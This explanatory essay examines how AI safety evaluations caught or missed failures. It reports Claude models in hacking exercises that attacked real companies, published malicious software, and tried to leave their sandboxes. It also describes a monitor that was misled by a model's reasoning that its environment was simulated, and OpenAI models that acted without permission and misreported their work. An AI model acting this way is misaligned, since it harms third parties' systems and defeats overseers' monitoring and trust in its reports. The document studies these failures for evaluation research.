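In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It continued even after recognising in its written reasoning that the system was real. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems and gave the model access to a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

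The earliest of these runs took place in April, but nobody at Anthropic or its partner noticed until July. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed either.

The exercises were meant to measure hacking ability, which helps explain why their grading missed the problem. A grader can measure that ability by checking whether the model found the flag. If a model attacks a real company and returns without the flag, such a grader records a failed attempt, just as it would if the model had given up. Aggressive behaviour would not look odd in these records either, because the task was to break into something. A test suite can therefore trigger a serious safety failure and record it in full without identifying it as one.

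Someone would have had to read the records with a different question in mind to find the six runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally relied on automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is poorly suited to events this rare, about one run in 23,500. A random sample of 1% of the records would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance.

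Even the special review missed an incident. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it from stopping. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into someone else's systems. The review had overlooked a set of records in which models had internet access. Anthropic found them while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

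Anthropic then searched about 481 million records from many kinds of tests and training. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million records, which a Claude model reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The search caught all four past incidents, a recall of 100%, which is a useful check that it worked. But with so few cases, a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The search's designers also knew about the four incidents, and any undiscovered ones might look different.

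Closer automated review might still have missed the Mythos 5 case. When Anthropic tested a monitor on the recorded run, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to treat the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the actions, their results and the instructions, it flagged about 50%.

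### An old weakness under new conditions

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models also showed two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

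Experiments on the records supported the new view. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run and edited the evidence to make it clearer the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, the same model took unauthorised actions on the live internet when the testers had deliberately given it access, so the misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation.

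Anthropic does not regard either form of misalignment as a new kind of failure, because it had described milder examples in earlier safety documents. Its tests had never included a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope.

Anthropic has since added such exercises to its standard pre-release tests, along with tasks that a model can complete only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Running the new tests on older models helps show whether the behaviour was new.

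| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Older models tried to leave the sandbox about as often as Mythos 5 did, so a suitable test could have revealed the problem earlier. The same is true of biased reasoning. In another set of simulations, most of Anthropic's models since the Claude 4 series reasoned with more bias on average than Mythos 5, but the company had not been tracking this closely. Earlier models also had the weakness seen in the hacking exercise, but it was far worse in Mythos 5 than in any earlier model in the table.

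Because an auditor agent created the situations, these percentages don't estimate rates in real use. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully in the hacking exercise, they always expressed the correct belief that the environment was simulated. A third new test imitates part of the Hugging Face attack, and none of the released models carried out that part.

Anthropic had a faint warning before it released Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model, one with tasks designed to teach it to respect boundaries and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and the company chose it. Anthropic now believes that removing the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

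With both GPT-4o and Mythos 5, clear evidence that people liked the product outweighed a weak warning. Testers were uneasy about GPT-4o, although the measurements were reassuring. For Mythos 5, a measurement gave a weak sign of a problem, but users preferred the model.

### Failures that tests caught before release

Tests can also reveal a problem in time for the developer to act. For example, OpenAI adjusted the GPT-6.2 models' refusals because tests showed regressions in jailbreak resistance. This partly mitigated the problem, according to thezvi.

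A fixed set of old jailbreaks, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, could detect such a decline, but OpenAI didn't name the test that found the regressions in its statement about them. Red-teamers might have found them through new attacks instead, so the case is only suggestive evidence for using fixed sets.

OpenAI also reported that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, but it released them anyway. Even when a suite detects a failure, the developer may decide that the model is good enough overall.

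OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of what its safety tests had found. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work. According to Mint, the model sometimes went ahead without asking permission in tests and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It was also less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within bounds.

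These problems resemble the ones OpenAI had seen in its long-running model a few months earlier. After missing the failure in that model, the company may well have built a test for it and used the test to catch it in a later model, but neither news report identifies the tests that led to the decision. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider change in the process that requires a model to pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to employee use to public release.

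### What published cases leave out

A failure in a released product can affect millions of people, who may complain in public, but when a developer catches a problem during testing, outsiders have no reason to hear about it. OpenAI wrote a long account of GPT-4o's sycophancy but mentioned the jailbreak regressions in GPT-6.2 in only one sentence. Its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra was unusually visible because it cancelled a planned release, and the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story.

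Counting published cases cannot show how well tests perform, because developers may not notice every miss or publish every case. Suppose one developer's tests catch 95 serious failures in a year and miss five, and the developer publishes two of the catches and four of the misses. Another developer's tests catch five failures and miss 95, but the developer notices only four of the misses and publishes those along with two of the catches. Both public records contain two catches and four misses, although the first developer's tests caught 95% of the failures and the second's caught 5%.

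Some failures that tests miss never become public because nobody finds them. Anthropic searched its old records only after OpenAI disclosed an attack, and found the January incident only because it was preparing material for outside investigators. Developers that don't search their records may appear to have fewer failures than those that do.

The published accounts also come mostly from the companies involved, which choose what to include and how to describe it, and have an interest in showing that they responded well. The accounts include embarrassing details, such as OpenAI's decision to go ahead despite its testers' unease, which is some reason to trust them. But Anthropic's view changed between July and September, which shows that even a frank early account can be wrong about the cause. Anthropic has published the record of the Mythos 5 run so that others can study it, and has signed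 an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, with access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

Each case proves that a particular set of tests had a gap. None gives how many failures the same tests caught or how many remain undiscovered, so the cases can't show how common such gaps are. Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 comes closest to a rate, but it measures how often models broke into real systems during certain hacking exercises, not what share of new failures a test suite misses.
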